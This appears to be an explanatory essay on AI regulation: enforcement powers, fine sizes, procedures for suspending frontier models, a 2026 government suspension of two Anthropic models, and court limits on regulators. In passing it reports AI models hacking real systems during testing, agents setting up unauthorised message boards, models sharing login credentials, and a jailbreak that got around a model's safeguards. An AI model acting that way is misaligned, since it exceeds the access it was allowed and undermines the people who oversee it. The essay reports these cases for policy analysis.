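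A separate investigator could also compare incidents at different companies. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents setting up unauthorised message boards. Each developer mostly sees its own incidents, much as the operators at Three Mile Island didn't benefit from an earlier incident at a similar plant in Ohio.

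Such a body wouldn't have to be large, but it would need computing power as well as experts. METR and Redwood used AI models heavily enough in six days to run up about $400,000 in usage, which is nearly 3% of the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. The body would also need access to models from more than one developer, so that it didn't have to use a model to help investigate that same model.

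## Which enforcement powers does each mandate need, and who reviews their use?

A regulator with a compliance mandate can do most of its work with information requests, inspections and fines. A regulator with a safety mandate also needs the power to order changes from a company that has broken no rule, and to suspend a dangerous model. Officials can misuse these powers, so courts and legislators usually review their use. But in June 2026, the US government relied on an export law that rules out most court review, and Anthropic withdrew its two newest models the same day.

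### From questions to suspension

From the mildest to the most severe, a regulator's main powers are:

1. Requesting information. Under a compliance mandate, officials need records that show whether a company kept its commitments. Under a safety mandate, they must also be able to ask about hazards that no rule mentions.
2. Inspecting the company, which for AI includes testing models and talking to engineers.
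3. Ordering a correction. With a compliance mandate, officials can order a company to do what the rules already require. With a safety mandate, they may have to order a safeguard that no rule mentions.
4. Fining the company. A fine punishes a breach, so it is less useful against a danger that breaks no rule, unless the company has ignored an order or a general duty.
5. Suspending or restricting the product.

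The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for large fines and for suspension, but is weaker on inspections and corrections. Auditors and IVOs would have wide access to developers, but the bill gives officials no express power to inspect a developer or test its models themselves. If an IVO found a serious danger that wasn't yet imminent, it isn't clear that anyone could order the developer to fix it.

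### Responsive regulation

Officials also have to decide which power to use first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should normally start with persuasion and get tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate. They drew these options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, warnings and fines further up, and the loss of a licence at the top. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

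Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator who punishes first makes well-meaning companies defensive, so they share less information. But if a regulator only ever persuades, dishonest companies will take advantage. A company that expects the regulator to escalate has good reason to cooperate early, so officials should rarely need to use their most severe powers, though they must have them for the threat to be credible.

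In the earlier example, a developer's models shared login credentials. A regulator with a safety mandate could first ask what the company planned to do about this. If the answer was poor, the regulator could order the company to keep the copies apart by a set date, fine it for missing the date, and finally suspend the model. A regulator with only a compliance mandate could only ask about the company's plans.

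Responsive regulation works best when the regulator has several penalties of increasing severity. If the regulator can only send a warning or shut down a company's main product, the warning may be too weak, and the company may not believe that officials would order the shutdown. The FRONTIER Act could cause this problem because it doesn't clearly give the regulator power to order corrections.

Escalating step by step also takes time, which officials won't have if a model is about to cause a catastrophe. An AI agent can do a lot of damage before its developer responds to a warning letter. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to intervene in what AI agents do.

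### Are the fines large enough?

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its rules on reporting, audits and IVOs, and up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an emergency order. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

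A leading developer's income gives a sense of scale for these amounts. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July, or about $178 million a day. The table shows the maximum fine for a single violation that lasts 100 days.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of a year's revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
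|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $100 million | 0.15% | About 13 hours |
| $10 million a day | $1 billion | 1.5% | Under 6 days |
| EU cap of 3% | $1.95 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The EU's cap depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue. If revenue triples in a year, 3% of the old figure is 1% of the new one. The American daily fines have no overall cap, and a court could count several violations at once.

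A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The same condition applies to a lenient IVO.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million (an invented figure) by skipping a required safeguard and releasing a model early. The $1 million daily fine, charged for 100 days, wouldn't deter the developer even if officials were certain to find out. A $10 million daily fine over the same period would deter it if the chance of detection was above 30%, and the EU's maximum fine would if the chance was above about 15%.

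If the chance of detection were only 5%, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion, about 9% of the company's annual revenue. If inspectors could raise that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $600 million would be enough. Legislators who want to avoid enormous fines therefore have to fund good inspections.

The $10 million fine applies to a company that disobeys an emergency order, and officials would often notice the disobedience. But if the suspended model brought in a quarter of the company's revenue, it would earn about $45 million a day, so the company could pay the fine and still profit from disobeying. Other penalties would probably matter more. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and a court would have to issue an injunction if the government showed a violation.

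Fines also do little to influence a company that wrongly believes its model is safe. It doesn't expect to be fined, so the size of the fine makes no difference.

### Three ways to stop a model

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Test | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Whether a restriction, withdrawal or recall is necessary and appropriate | If the company challenges the decision |
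| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Normally only after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | The federal government, with a judge's approval | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Before the government can block the model |

The EU's procedure is probably the slowest of the three. The Commission may start with a "structured dialogue" with the company, and it normally evaluates a model before demanding that the company reduce a systemic risk. These demands are formally "requests" under Article 93, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The company has a right to be heard and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, though suing doesn't automatically suspend it. Article 93 doesn't set an expiry date for a restriction.

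The FRONTIER Act's procedure is faster and has more deadlines:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The government has to hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
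3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts up to 90 days.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but isn't supposed to decide the technical question afresh.
5. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

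An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making small changes and renaming the model.

Courts can't review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer makes a constitutional claim. So if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, it seems no court could ever decide whether it was justified. The Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts, but a 45-day suspension could still seriously harm a company.

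Anthropic's draft closes this gap by requiring a judge's approval first. According to The Straits Times, the government could then block the release or use of a model. US judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so the delay could be short. A judge at an urgent hearing would probably have to rely heavily on the government's experts, but officials would still have to present their evidence to someone who didn't work for them.

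A law could also let officials act first and seek approval soon afterwards. Under US surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent in an emergency, but has to apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could similarly let the Secretary suspend a model immediately, with the order lapsing after a week unless a judge approved it.

### When does a halt cost less than waiting?

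Let *C* be the cost of a temporary halt, *L* the loss if the model causes a disaster, and *p* the probability that it would do so during that period. If the halt would certainly prevent the disaster, it costs less than waiting when

*p* > *C* / *L*

The harms of a halt include lost revenue and disruption to customers, some of whom may use the model to defend computer systems. The table uses invented costs and losses to show the probability above which a 45-day halt is worthwhile.

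| Loss from the disaster | Halt costs $1 billion | Halt costs $2 billion | Halt costs $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The probability of disaster needed to justify a halt ranges from 0.1% to 40%, depending mostly on how bad the disaster would be. If a halt prevented only half of the expected harm, perhaps because criminals had already copied the model, every figure would double. If the disaster would cause $1 billion of property damage and hurt nobody, a $2 billion halt wouldn't be worthwhile even if the damage was certain. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at about that level, so the Secretary could lawfully order a halt that did more harm than good.

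If one expert puts the probability of a $100 billion loss at 0.5% and another at 5%, they will disagree about whether to order a $2 billion halt to prevent it, since the halt is worth its cost only if the probability is above 2%.

A quick investigation makes the decision easier. Suppose engineers could establish within a week whether the danger was real, and officials would continue the halt only if it was. The first week would cost about $310 million. Starting the halt would then be worthwhile if the probability of real danger was above about 0.3%, so both experts would agree to it. Early expiry dates and fast reviews therefore protect companies and also make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

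### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

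**The legal basis was novel.** Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

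The department fairly regularly sends such private letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer abroad receives the model's answers, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, indicating that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

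The government could reply that foreign companies might use a model's answers to train a rival, which would transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thinks some dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would be a better argument for controlling those outputs than for banning all foreign access.

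The reasons were disputed. Lutnick didn't explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials described the evidence only verbally. They were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find.

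David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a very different account. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted an unnamed official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Without a published technical finding, outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

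Congress got some answers in July, after the order had ended. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department and mentioned CAISI. He also said other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter, because it didn't need their review.

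On 26 June the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. DW reported that in return, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, among other commitments. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it wasn't clear what technical or policy changes the company had made to satisfy the government.

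**There was almost no way to appeal.** The 2018 Act (text on govinfo) exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described licensing decisions under it as "final and unreviewable". A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but that is little help when the Secretary himself signed the letter.

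Courts can still consider claims that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their legal authority, though such claims are hard to win. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made such claims in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, say what would end the suspension, send Congress a copy of the order within three days and offer a hearing. But the suspension lasted less than three weeks, so it could have ended before any court had power to review it. A future Secretary might also avoid the bill's limits by giving a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts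 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Officials can also get companies to comply without issuing an order. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers, at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process. In the terms of responsive regulation, this is persuasion backed by a severe threat, and it leaves no formal decision for a court to review.

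### How US courts limit broad mandates

Judges may read an agency's powers narrowly even when it has a statute written for the purpose. A US law required the Environmental Protection Agency to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency used this to push electricity generation away from coal. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of such economic and political significance. An AI regulator that tried to license every frontier model under a vague duty to protect the public would probably lose in court for the same reason, so an express power to suspend models is much safer.

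The 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* freed judges from having to accept agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Congress can still write a statute that leaves a question to an agency, for instance by telling officials to require "appropriate" safeguards. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so judges might end up defining it. The bill's sponsors could avoid this by expressly authorizing the Under Secretary to define the term.

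*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was more favourable to broad mandates. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power by letting the Federal Communications Commission set charges to subsidise phone and internet services. The court disagreed because Congress had given the agency enough guidance. A duty to prevent listed kinds of catastrophe probably gives enough guidance too.

A private company also helped the commission calculate the charges. The court accepted this because the company only advised the commission, which made the final decision. IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would assess and recommend, so they should be fairly safe from a similar challenge. A law that let a private IVO ban a model would be easier to challenge.

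In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. An AI agency that imposed large fines itself, without going to court, might violate the same right. The FRONTIER Act probably avoids this problem because it would have the Attorney General sue in court.

These rulings still allow Congress to create a safety mandate, but they mean Congress should say clearly which powers come with it. The regulator will also need good evidence for each decision, as the road safety agency learned from its defeats in court.

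### Can the regulator be independent of the president?

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had acted lawfully.

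National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the court left almost nothing of a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. The only possible exception is for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that the court treated the Federal Reserve differently.

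Chief Justice John Roberts argued that such officials use the president's power and must therefore be responsible to him. On this view, the president's power to dismiss regulators makes them more accountable, because voters can hold the president responsible for the regulators' actions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes her as saying that the ruling gives the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown".

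An AI regulator that issues licences or suspends models would clearly exercise executive power, so Congress probably couldn't protect its head from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act doesn't try to, and it would have the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without a Senate vote. The president can dismiss the Secretary, so the president could replace an official who refused to suspend a critic's model or insisted on suspending a supporter's.

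A body that only investigated accidents and made recommendations might have a better claim to protection, but the ruling doesn't settle this.

### Arbitrary power and capture

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use unfounded safety claims to block companies they dislike. A broad mandate makes this easier, because almost any advanced model poses some danger that an official could cite. Critics of broad powers have a good example in the June suspension. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February, and the company was still fighting the ban in court. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials wanted to punish the company, and they may have had a real security concern. But a government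 that doesn't publish its reasons can't easily show that it acted fairly.

A captured regulator leaves its powers unused. The offshore drilling agency accepted companies' assurances about blowouts, and senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts. AI regulators could face at least as much pressure, because they would oversee a few very rich companies that the government wants to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Capture is harder to challenge than an unfair order, because an official who does nothing leaves no decision to dispute. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court said courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Private assessors could also become too lenient. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

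### What could keep the regulator honest?

The safeguards in the FRONTIER Act mostly restrain officials when they act, and do much less to address a failure to act. For example, the Secretary has to make a written finding before issuing a final order. Writing one takes little effort, and it would have answered many of the questions about the June suspension. But if an IVO refers an imminent danger to the Secretary and the Secretary does nothing, the bill doesn't require a written explanation. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to act within a week or explain in writing why not.

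The bill has another loophole. The Secretary must include a technical assessment in a final order only if the department has already published relevant methods for making one, so a Secretary can avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

Expiry dates stop an order from continuing just because nobody has reviewed it. They work less well if officials renew orders by copying the previous finding. An order could also lapse while a model was still dangerous if an understaffed department couldn't finish the paperwork in time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes that the Secretary would also have to lift an order early once the company had met its conditions or the risk had passed.

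Hearings let the company correct mistakes, which would have helped in a dispute about what a jailbreak could do. However, the person in charge could be someone the Secretary chose, and the bill gives no right to take part to people the model might harm. A hearing therefore protects better against an unjustified suspension than against a negligent decision to lift one.

Reports to Congress could help with both problems. Besides the three-day notice, the Secretary would have to report every six months on how the department had used its emergency powers. The report would have to list the orders issued, but not the warnings from IVOs that the Secretary decided to ignore. Including those warnings would let legislators ask why the Secretary hadn't acted. This would help only if legislators were interested, and Congress paid little attention to the offshore drilling agency's safety work until after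 the Gulf spill.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have ended most of its main provisions after three years, forcing Congress to reconsider them once it had some experience with AI regulation. Cato generally favours limited government, but it thought the clause was perhaps the draft's biggest problem, because the whole system could disappear soon after companies and officials had built it. A sunset clause also helps an industry that wants to escape regulation, since the industry only has to persuade Congress to do nothing. The July bill has no such clause. Congress could compromise by putting an expiry date on the emergency power and making the audits and incident reports permanent.

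To address capture more directly, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that public interest groups see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to go to court. The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general part of this role, but they couldn't make the Secretary suspend a model.

Giving outside groups full access to the reports would be harder for AI than for most industries, because a report describing how to get around a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Congress could instead let a few outsiders with security clearances see the reports and tell the relevant committees when they think the regulator is ignoring a danger.
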